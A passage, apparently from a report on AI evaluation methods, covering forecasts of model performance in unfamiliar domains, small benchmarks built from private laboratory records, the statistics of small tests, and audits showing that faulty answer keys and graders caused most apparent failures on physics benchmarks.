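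One model classifies the texts, and a second model predicts which classifications are wrong. The researchers use the share of texts with no predicted error to estimate accuracy and rank the domains. They tried this on two tasks: detecting offensive language in tweets from 15 American cities, and classifying reviews from 15 Amazon product categories as positive, neutral or negative.

Large language models were the best error predictors, ranking the domains better than measures of how much a domain's language differs from the training text. But the rankings changed with the choice of classifier and domains, and Rammouz and colleagues describe commonly used methods as "fragile under real distributional variation".

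Rankings were more reliable when the domains differed more in true accuracy. When the researchers artificially added errors to widen the gap between the best and worst domains, the rankings gradually improved. This pattern limits the harm from a wrong order, since swapping two domains with nearly equal accuracy matters little. But a developer without labels doesn't know how large the gaps are, so it can't tell whether to trust the ranking. Even a correct ranking doesn't give the accuracy itself, so the clinics' language might come last with 85% accuracy or with 30%.

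Reliable rankings also require the second model to recognise the first model's mistakes. This is easier for English tweets and product reviews than for medical notes in a small language. If both models learned from web text with very little of that language, the second may miss the first model's errors, much as the weather models trained without strong storms agreed on the wrong forecast for Hurricane Lee.

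### Validation on public data

All these methods assume that the new field resembles fields where someone has already measured performance. The clearest evidence of what happens when it doesn't comes from ADeLe, where accuracy fell from familiar tasks to new tasks and again to new benchmarks. In PRECOG, GPT-5's average error was similar on papers that introduced a new test (15.1 points) and papers that used an established one (14.7 points), but this doesn't show how well it would predict scores in an unfamiliar field. A new test can cover a familiar subject, and the 79 newest scores all came from papers on language processing, machine learning or artificial intelligence.

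The other studies also rely mainly on public data. ADeLe's questions came mostly from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes them as "a curated collection of public benchmarks". All 16 datasets in the image study are public, including the two from Africa, and so are the tweets and product reviews. Such studies can include a field only after someone has collected examples, written an answer key and published both. By then, the field has less of the data scarcity that made its results hard to predict. Hospital records and classified work may never be included, because privacy law or secrecy prevents their publication.

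The average error of 14 points therefore describes the kinds of tests that AI researchers choose to publish, and errors in unpublished fields could be larger or smaller. In PRECOG, GPT-5 was most accurate on multilingual tests, with an average error of 12 points. That result may not apply to the clinics, because the figure is based on 60 scores and published multilingual tests are often translations of familiar English ones, which may make them easier to forecast than an original test of medical notes.

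Forecasts may be less accurate in fields with little public data. Park and colleagues warn that they may be biased towards well-studied domains and datasets that are easy to describe. A forecaster with few results from a field has to rely on tests that sound similar, so it might treat a medical test in the clinics' language much like one in a larger language and forecast too high a score. Contamination could also make forecasts too high, because a method that learns from inflated public scores will predict equally high scores on private questions. ADeLe's scale for unusual questions can partly correct for contamination, but only to the extent that the rating model can estimate which questions have appeared online.

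Forecasts from public results are also a poor way to find blind spots, because developers form their beliefs from the same results. The prediction for Apertus-70B in English was far too high, but most people would have found it reasonable. Even a correct forecast can mislead if the planned test equips the model badly, as the first Brainfuck test did with GPT-5.4.

Researchers could test part of the objection with existing data. They could sort the PRECOG scores by how much public material exists on each subject and check whether the errors grow as the material becomes scarcer, much as the Runs N' Poses benchmark sorts molecules by their similarity to the training data. If the errors did grow, a developer could at least widen its margin for an obscure subject.

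In fields that never publish their tests, a hospital or laboratory could describe its private test to forecasters, record their forecasts, run the model and publish only the size of the forecast errors, without sharing any questions. If the errors were similar to those in PRECOG, 30 private tests would be enough to estimate the average error to within about four points.

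## Small tests built from unpublished laboratory records

Laboratories have plenty of material for private tests, because most of what happens in them is never published. A biology paper usually describes the experiments that worked and shows the clearest images. Failed attempts stay in notebooks, along with the reasons someone changed a temperature or discarded a sample. A language model trained on biology papers therefore learns mostly from tidy results, and test questions based on those papers also cover mostly tidy results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that benchmarks built around published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab work with biological samples.

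Much of the missing knowledge concerns protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes how scientists get a published protocol to work by trial and error, adjusting it for their instruments, replacing chemicals with ones they already have, and tuning times and concentrations. Notebooks can also contradict a published analysis. In a trial that gave novices a language model to help with laboratory work, the original paper counted four people who had chosen the wrong DNA fragments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the notebooks and found 27, as they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*.

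Four tests from the second half of 2026 use raw data or private records of this kind. All are small, with 20 to 149 tasks each.

### From raw data to the next experiment

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short. Singhal describes typical mistakes from a related test, such as treating a measurement as a result without considering calibration, assuming that a sample is pure despite visible signs that it isn't, or overlooking a small change in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

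That related test, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), comes from the laboratory software company Benchling, where Singhal is president. The team compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for new experiments on Benchling's platform, and turned the changes into questions. The rubrics give credit for a suitable change and for dealing with its effects on later steps. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each question, and 149 questions from 96 protocols remained.

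Nine models with internet access answered every question ten times. Claude Opus 5 earned an average of 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models did comparatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, but worse when a task required a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach.

Kimi K3 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on average, but when only the best of ten answers counted, it scored 62.8% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.5%, because its answers varied more. A scientist would benefit from that variety only if they could tell which answer was best.

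Experts can also write realistic questions from scratch. For *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks, and independent reviewers agreed in 98.3% of their ratings that the tasks reflected realistic work. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that such tasks may still differ from the changes that real laboratories make, which depend on the chemicals, instruments and earlier results at hand. But a change that one scientist made may not be the only good one. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on requests that users sent to a scientific agent, says that both it and BenchBench-Protocol give up "a clean reference key" in exchange for realism.

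*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tests how well agents decide what a laboratory should do next. (LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology research tasks, is a different test.) LabBench has 20 tasks built from drug discovery and genomics records. Each task includes the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, but not the laboratory's interpretation or choice. Each task's rubric has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria (406 across all tasks) for comparing the agent's answer with what the laboratory decided.

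Five agents tried each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three met between 18.4% and 29.6%. Together, the agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, agents had to choose between two sets of conditions for cutting DNA into fragments with an enzyme before sequencing. All five agents chose the set whose most common fragments were longer, at 238 base pairs instead of 210. They ignored a broad shoulder on its graph, which was caused by uncut DNA. The laboratory had chosen the other set, which gave a clean result.

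A model that scores low on LabBench may still be able to improve laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. That figure describes how well the changed protocol worked, whereas LabBench measures agreement with a laboratory's decision. An agent could therefore lose points for proposing a better experiment than the one the laboratory chose.

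Bio-Probe largely avoids this problem because its questions are about the outcomes of experiments. OpenAI describes this internal, exploratory test in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. According to a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made the results public. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't simply remember them from a paper.

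### Adding one sentence

Reilly and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked the knowledge to make better decisions or had failed to use it. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added to each task a sentence that pointed to evidence already in the records, without stating the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
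|---|---|---|
| Choose the next two drug experiments | 20% | 75% |
| Review a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Identify candidate protein-coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Compare evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choose conditions for cutting DNA | 35% | 40% |

In the drug task, a compound strongly activated NF-κB, a group of proteins that control many genes, shortly before cells died. The records did not show whether this activity caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

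GPT-6 Astra tried each hinted task only once, but luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. If it had a 20% chance of making each decision correctly on a second try without help, it would get all five right about once in 3,000 attempts. The original test had therefore not fully elicited the model's capabilities.

It is less clear how much the hints gave away, because they were written by people who knew the answers. In the drug task, most agents had already designed the right experiment, and the hint nearly revealed which of two options to put first. A stronger test would use hints written by biologists who had not seen the laboratory's decision, and compare them with equally specific sentences about irrelevant evidence. In the DNA-cutting task, the five-point gain equals one criterion out of 20, so the hint may have corrected the decision without improving the rest of the analysis.

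The score without hints is the better guide for a laboratory that wants an agent to work alone, because nobody will know which hint to give. The score with hints is more relevant to misuse, since a knowledgeable person could supply the hint. A developer could also turn the drug hint into a standing instruction for all tasks. If that raised scores on tasks that weren't used to write the instruction, ordinary users could benefit too.

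### What a perfect score can rule out

A small test can reveal a large weakness, but it can't establish that a model rarely fails. Suppose a model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

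The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the exact formula to tests the same size as the four laboratory tests, treating each task as an independent pass or fail. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a model that passes half the tasks.

| Number of tasks | Test of that size | Upper bound after a perfect score | Margin around a score of 50% |
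|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | LabBench | 13.9% | ±22 points |
| 21 | Bio-Probe | 13.3% | ±21 points |
| 100 | BioBasicsBench | 3.0% | ±10 points |
| 149 | BenchBench-Protocol | 2.0% | ±8 points |
| 299 | – | 1.0% | ±6 points |

LabBench and BenchBench-Protocol give partial credit, which usually makes the margin narrower. But even an agent that fully solved all 20 LabBench tasks might fail about one similar task in seven.

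No agent met any of LabBench's 13 criteria about which experiment should come first, but an agent that could meet each such criterion 20% of the time would still miss all 13 about once in 18 attempts. Similarly, five successes in five hinted tasks show with 95% confidence only that such hints would work on at least 55% of similar decisions.

The range is also wide when a model makes a single error. If it gets 49 of 50 answers right, a score of 98%, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 89% to 99.95%. A model at the lower limit would get 49 or more right only 2.5% of the time, as would a model at the upper limit get 49 or fewer. A user could therefore see an error as often as once in about nine answers or as rarely as once in about 2,000.

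It takes 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%. With one failure, the required total rises to 473 tasks. Many good models would not pass the test on the first attempt, since a model that fails once in 200 tasks has only a 22% chance of completing 299 without an error. The clinics' doctors could write ten questions to catch a gross mistake in a forecast, but they are unlikely to write hundreds to show that a model is safe to use unsupervised.

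A model can also do well on Bio-Probe by chance. If each of the 21 results required one yes-or-no prediction, and half of the hypotheses were correct, a model would need at least 15 right answers to make guessing an implausible explanation, since random guesses would reach that score 4% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would reach it only 55% of the time. If most of the hypotheses were correct, a model could also score well by always predicting success, without understanding any of the experiments.

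### Why related items count for less

All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. Ten questions about one experiment provide less information than ten questions about ten experiments, because a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all ten wrong. Statisticians convert related items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

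Here *m* is the number of items in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all the items in a group right or all of them wrong.

Bio-Probe's seven academics contributed an average of three results each. Results from one academic could easily be related, since they may involve the same organism or method. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the 21 results would count as about 10 independent ones. If it were 1, they would count as seven, and a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%.

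Sivakumar and colleagues allow for such relationships in BenchBench-Protocol by resampling whole protocols. A program draws 96 protocols at random from the original 96, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average score on their questions. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 5, the interval runs from 56.8% to 61.5%. Each model gave 1,490 answers, with ten attempts at each question. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of the model's inconsistency but don't add any new laboratory work, so the answers are not all independent tests. The new versions of problems in the mathematics study had the same limit.

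LabBench's 406 criteria belong to 20 tasks. If all the criteria were independent, GPT-6 Astra's 95% interval would be about 36% to 46%. The published interval is 34% to 48%, which is as wide as one based on roughly 190 independent criteria.

Different agents also tend to make the same mistakes. All five missed the same 182 LabBench criteria, compared with about 59 if each agent's failures had been scattered at random. Overlap is likely because some criteria are harder than others. Still, a laboratory that asked a second agent to check the first would get much less protection than two independent opinions would provide.

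### Which tasks get into the test

A larger test reduces the effect of chance, but not the bias from choosing tasks that differ from the work being assessed. BenchBench-Protocol contains only difficult tasks, and Sivakumar and colleagues warn that its scores may not reflect performance on the routine adjustments that make up most daily work. Gamow reworked tasks that an AI solver passed too easily.

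Suppose 80% of a laboratory's questions are routine and a model answers 95% of those correctly, but only 40% of the hard ones. Its success rate across all the work is 84%. On a test that contains only hard questions, it will score about 40%, and adding more of them would only narrow the confidence interval around a figure that doesn't describe most of the work. Conversely, a test made up of easy, well-documented cases would make the model look safe for decisions it usually gets wrong.

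Private records are selective too. BenchBench-Protocol can include only changes that someone entered on Benchling's platform, so it has no questions about a scientist's unrecorded habits, such as tilting a tube or waiting a little longer. Seven academics who are willing to share unpublished results with OpenAI may also work on different problems from those who are not.

Grading can also matter more than the number of tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers in BenchBench-Protocol, including its own. When Claude Opus 5 regraded the answers to 20 tasks, every model's score rose, by 5.7 points on average. Its own score rose most, from 55.0% to 65.6%, which is more than four times the margin of error in its published result. In Sivakumar and colleagues' figures, the 95% interval for the change excludes zero for every model, although they report no significant differences between the graders.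 The ranking hardly changed, so the test is better evidence of which model is stronger than of how much laboratory work a model can do.

Scores also depend on how unusable answers are scored. GLM 5.2 formatted its response incorrectly in 12.1% of attempts, and each of these scored zero. Counting only its usable answers would raise its score from 36.9% to about 42%. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of requests, and these also scored zero, although a refusal shows little about what a model could do. Reviewers checked that the questions were answerable, but nobody measured how human scientists would score on them, so a score of 59% could be well below a typical scientist's or close to it.

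### Secrecy and outside checking

The companies behind these tests all have an interest in the results. OpenAI sells the models it tests with BioBasicsBench and Bio-Probe, so it benefits when a new model appears more useful than the last. Gamow offers to produce similar tasks at scale for partners, and low scores that rise after a hint help advertise such data. Benchling offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI, and Singhal argues that models need to learn from real experiments as well as published papers. *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Benchling is also betting on AI agents for scientific work, which gives it a reason to want capable models. Benchling has since released a second test, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), on designing cloning experiments.

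Outside checking is more valuable when a company has an interest in the result, although that interest does not make the result wrong. Publishing the questions and answers risks contaminating the training data of later models. If the company keeps them private, outsiders cannot see whether the recorded decision was sensible, whether the rubric penalises a good alternative, or whether the company left out tasks on which its model did badly. The answers may also be faulty, as low scores in theoretical physics have shown.

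These tests are also hard to keep secret. An evaluator who tests another company's model through its online service normally has to send that company the questions, but can keep the answers private. Bio-Probe will stop being secret as the academics publish their results, and replacing it will require new experiments.

Partial disclosure can help readers evaluate a test. Sivakumar and colleagues published several sample tasks with their rubrics, which lets readers judge the style of the questions but not whether the samples are typical. A company could also let independent biologists inspect a whole test under a confidentiality agreement and publish their assessment, including how many answers they dispute.

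A hospital or laboratory can also give its private test to an outside evaluator. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement for tests of biological misuse. SecureBio received the model three weeks before its public release and accepted OpenAI's suggestions on how to elicit its best performance, but kept control of its own methods. It also reviewed its work against a public standard for transparent assessments. An evaluator with the same independence could run the private test without publishing the records.

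Bio-Probe's short useful life could make it easier to check. OpenAI could now publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, answers and model predictions, which would keep them secret but make any later change detectable. Once the academics had published their results, OpenAI could release the full set, and anyone could compare the predictions with the experiments.

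## Theoretical physics: low scores caused by faulty tests

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) attributes most of the best AI models' apparent failures on six physics benchmarks to faults in the tests. It describes an audit in which physicists, mostly at Yale, examined the questions, answer keys and grading. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of challenges modelled on small research projects, and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists who used such models in their work reported much better results. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the CritPt challenges that the auditors kept and 78.7% on the HLE-Physics questions they kept.

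### Why the low scores were believable

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully made test. More than 50 physicists wrote new, unpublished problems based on their own research. Each challenge took experts more than 40 hours on average and went through several rounds of revision and review. The answers are long formulas or precise numbers, which a model is very unlikely to guess. To prevent contamination, the answers to 70 of the 71 challenges are kept private. Developers send a full set of answers to a server, which returns only the percentage it accepts.

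GPT-5 scored 5.7% in 2025, or 10.6% when it could run code. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models were far from solving unfamiliar research problems at the level of a junior researcher. The Decoder drew a similar conclusion when Gemini 3 Pro later led the ranking with 9.1%. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025), Lu, Jin and colleagues judged language models inadequate for theoretical physics and argued that better prompts alone would not fix this.

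The scarcity of training material was a plausible explanation for the low scores. A forum post titled *ai is bad at physics* points out that programmers have written most kinds of software a hundred times over on the internet, while an obscure physical model may appear in only a few papers that are hard to obtain. Some of the weakness in 2025 was probably real, but it is unclear how much, because Ansari and colleagues tested newer models and did not regrade GPT-5's answers.

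### Model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors

The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A model error means the question was sound, the answer key was right and the model was wrong. A grader error means the model gave the right answer but the grading program rejected it. A benchmark error means the question or the answer key was defective.

A grader error occurred on a problem about a rope in PHYBench, a benchmark that goes up to the level of the Physics Olympiad. Three identical balls of weight *P* touch each other on a smooth surface, and a rope around them holds them together. A fourth identical ball rests on top, and the question asks for the tension *T* in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a horizontal force of *P*/(3√2). The rope turns through 120° as it passes around each ball, so it pulls the ball inwards with a force of √3 *T*. Setting the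 two forces equal gives

*T* = *P*/(3√6)

which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer. The answer key has √6 *P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6 *P*/(3 × 6), which is the same thing, and both equal about 0.136 *P*. PHYBench's program compares the structure of the two formulas, and it gave the model zero.

Some benchmark errors could be found without a specialist. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄), where the angles are those between pairs of stars. The answer key gives −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. A question in PRISM-Physics, another of the six benchmarks, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither its speed nor the distance.

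Other flaws are visible only to people who know the field. In one CritPt challenge, the task is to find the lowest energy of a model of a magnet with the interaction strength set to 1. The challenge doesn't specify whether this number multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions, and because each interaction involves two of these matrices or operators, the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

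### The corrected scores

The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over repeated attempts. The first three benchmarks draw on existing exercises and examinations, while experts wrote new questions for the other three. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, the theory of how solids and similar materials behave.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
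|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The auditors reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on the first four benchmarks and found 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and only 12 model errors. In HLE-Physics alone, they counted 86 defective questions out of 202. A physicist who made no mistakes would therefore have scored at most about 57% on the original version, unless some of their answers happened to match faulty reference answers.

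Faulty questions also hid differences between models. On the original HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all scored between 47.0% and 47.3%. After the corrections, they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%.

The remaining errors were often failures to answer the exact question. One problem required the sum of three numbers that describe the symmetry of certain diagrams. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead. On another problem, it decided whether a material was superconducting but didn't apply its answer to a limiting case that the question allowed, in which electrons cannot move between atoms. A user who checked only the physics might miss such mistakes.

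### How far to trust the audit

On the first four benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions for which the original grader had rejected every attempt in a separate run of GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. The auditors removed the questions they found defective and kept the others they had reviewed, along with 252 they had not reviewed because the grader had accepted an answer. GPT-5.6-Sol had truly failed only 12 of the remaining 359 questions in that run, so it was almost certain to score well on the others. Any flawed question also stayed in the test if the model had matched its faulty answer. The corrected scores on these four benchmarks are therefore better evidence of faulty tests than of the model's ability.

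The labels also involved judgement. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of these disputes, both reviewers thought the model had not made an error and differed only on whether the question or the grader was faulty. The other 22 were about whether the model had made an error. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, such errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. The reviewers saw an AI-generated assessment of each case, though, which may have pushed them towards the same view.

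CMT-Benchmark provides cleaner evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them, and found 30 defective. They repaired 29, usually by correcting the answer or stating a missing assumption, and dropped one. With the same tools and grader, the model's score rose by 26 points after the repairs. However, only one specialist checked each question. The specialists could also use AI tools, although they had to verify the results themselves. A specialist who relied too heavily on a model could have copied its mistake into the answer key.

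### The gap on CritPt

The auditors had the expertise to review 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges. They found 21 defective, repaired 19 and dropped two. But these flaws account for little of the change in GPT-5.6-Sol's score. The model scored 82.6% on the original versions of the 56 challenges, and the repairs added only about five points. It must have given the answer the auditors thought the author intended on at least 11 of the 21 defective questions, presumably by choosing the usual convention.

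Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 32.3% and 82.6% to differences in evaluation. The choice of challenges cannot explain a gap that large. The official score corresponds to about 23 of the 70 challenges, so even if all 23 were among the 56, the official score on those 56 would be only about 40%.

Tools probably explain part of the difference. The official figure comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the models without an agent program, while the auditors ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, where it could use tools. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the challenges that the auditors kept. Its original score corresponds to about 12 challenges, so keeping only 54 could have raised it to 23% at most, and the rest of the increase must come from repairs and grading.

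Nobody outside the CritPt team can tell exactly what went wrong in the grading, because the official answers are private and the server reports only totals. The auditors had to derive their own answers. Some official answers may be wrong, or the grading program may reject correct submissions. By default, it checks exact results to 12 significant digits, and it accepts an answer with several parts only if every part matches.

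A second audit found similar problems. Ansari and colleagues report that, for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the challenges, and the model then scored 88.4%. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from Yale because Anthropic used a different model and different corrections. Anthropic also benefits from a high score. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had the best official score on the original version in late November, at still only 35.7%. The CritPt team has since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of its harder problems in its overall index of model ability.

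### Fifty new problems

Corrected versions of old tests cannot fully settle how good the models are, because people judged what to correct after seeing the models' answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 50 new problems from across theoretical physics.

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of whose answers were known, easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, they changed the setting of a calculation in one of their recent papers. For example, one paper studied a type of black hole in five dimensions, and the new problem asks for a related quantity in four. The contributor needed about a day to adapt the original calculation. Writing questions this way saves time in a field with few experts, since the contributor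 already has the code and the notes, while anyone else must reconstruct the method first. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI agents could solve, so that the collection would resemble real calculations and not only the ones that agents find difficult.

The organisers also avoided the mistake with the rope by asking for numbers instead of formulas, since a program can compare two numbers without doing any algebra. One contributor originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for every quantity in the formula and asked for the rate in two cases.

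Five agents tried the problems on two tracks. Both tracks let them write and run programs, but only one gave them web access.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web access cost about $2.33 per problem. Each agent tried each problem once per track, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%.

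At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues went back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the agent's answers turned out to be right in every case. Without that check, TheoPhysEval would have underrated the agent too, even though leading specialists had written the solutions, working on problems close to their own papers. The organisers also found two questions that did not specify which conventions to use, and accepted the alternatives that agents had chosen.

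The only problem that no agent solved may be unfair. Agents are shown a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, with no derivative of order higher than one. The contributor's equation includes a term that depends on the curve's value at an earlier time, as well as fractional derivatives, a generalisation that many physicists never use. Chandra and colleagues defend the problem, arguing that researchers sometimes have to bend the rules to explain messy data. An auditor using Ansari and colleagues' labels might well have called it a benchmark error.

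The experts rechecked their solutions when an agent disagreed with them, so an error shared by both would have gone unnoticed. A shared error is unlikely when the expert and the agent work out a precise number separately, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

### What web access changed

Together, the five agents solved 177 of 250 problems with web access and 174 without it. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. One problem identifies a solution of the equations of gravity only by its parameter values and the number of the paper that describes it. A person could not start without reading the paper, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved the problem offline.

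The small average difference is weaker evidence than this example, because it hides larger changes in both directions. In 22 cases an agent succeeded only with web access, and in 19 it succeeded only without. Some of these differences are chance, but finding the right paper sometimes made an agent do worse. Claude Opus 5.5 solved a problem about particles in a swirling fluid offline, but with web access it found the relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of the ones in the question. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM took the paper's five-dimensional formulas and failed to adapt them to four dimensions. Four of GLM's extra successes offline came from one set of linked problems, where a single early sign error had made the whole set wrong with web access.

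A weak agent may therefore gain little from the web because it misuses what it finds, not because it already knows the material. The strongest agents clearly knew a lot of specialist physics, though they may not have remembered every formula exactly. Unlike a birthday, a formula can be derived from other facts, so a model that recalls part of a derivation can often work out the rest. This may be why rare physics papers were less of an obstacle than their rarity would suggest.

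Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that accuracy on physics benchmarks in general cannot separate reasoning from recognition of a familiar pattern. The problems in TheoPhysEval had new answers but could mostly be solved with existing methods. The results are good evidence that agents can adapt a published calculation, which is much of what a working physicist might want from them, but they do not show that agents can conduct research on an open question.

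### What a trustworthy answer key requires

Errors in a test matter more as models improve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions are defective and that a model always fails those. If it solves half of the sound questions, it fails 525 in total, and defects cause fewer than 10% of those failures. If it solves 90% of the sound questions, it fails 145, and defects cause more than a third. An evaluator might reasonably ignore the defects when examining the weaker model's failures, but would badly misjudge the stronger model by doing the same.

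The same arithmetic applies when a benchmark keeps only questions that models fail. A benchmark made of the stronger model's 145 failures on the 1,000 questions above would be 34% defective, although only 5% of the original questions were. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions this way to keep the exam difficult, which may help explain why so many of its physics questions were faulty.

In a narrow speciality, the person who wrote a question may be one of the few people who could find a mistake in its answer, and has little reason to look for one if everyone expects models to do badly. CritPt's reviewers checked the derivations and worked through several drafts with the question writers, but people who work on the same subject may share an unstated convention without noticing it.

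A better check is to have a second specialist solve each problem from the written question alone, without help from any model that will take the test. If the specialist's answer differs from the answer key, one of them is wrong or the question allows both. This is slow when a single problem can take an expert a day, but a random sample is enough to reveal widespread defects. If specialists independently solved 30 randomly chosen questions and matched the answer key every time, the test's users could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of its questions had such defects.

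The grading program also needs to be tested. Its makers can give it correct answers in several equivalent forms, along with answers that are nearly right, and check that it accepts every correct answer and rejects the others. To grade formulas, the program can substitute a few numbers for the symbols and compare the results. For example, with *P* set to 1, both answers to the rope problem give 0.136.

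Once models have taken the test, people need to recheck some of the answers that the grader accepted as well as those it rejected. Otherwise corrections can only raise the scores. Good questions to check first are those where several strong models agree with one another but not with the answer key. Their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, because models often share mistakes, as the five agents did on LabBench's laboratory decisions. When a benchmark's answers are private, its maintainers can give a trusted outsider the results for each question, which would have made the trouble with CritPt much easier to find.

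The clinics' developer could apply the central check at small scale by asking a second doctor to answer the ten local questions without seeing the first doctor's answers. If the doctors disagree on three questions, a model that scores seven out of ten might be wrong on three questions or none, and the doctors would have to agree on the correct answers before the developer could use the score.

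## Research tasks with no answer key

Specialists had already solved the 49 theoretical physics questions that GPT-6 Astra answered correctly. Original research has no answer key because nobody knows the result yet. A grader can still check whether the work is honest and complete, and whether it meets a standard that a specialist set in advance. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) graded 135 AI-written research papers this way, and none passed.

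### Fifteen unpublished follow-ups

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each would deserve publication if done well. The work requires only a computer. Some tasks require a method that beats an existing one. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. In those, the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question.

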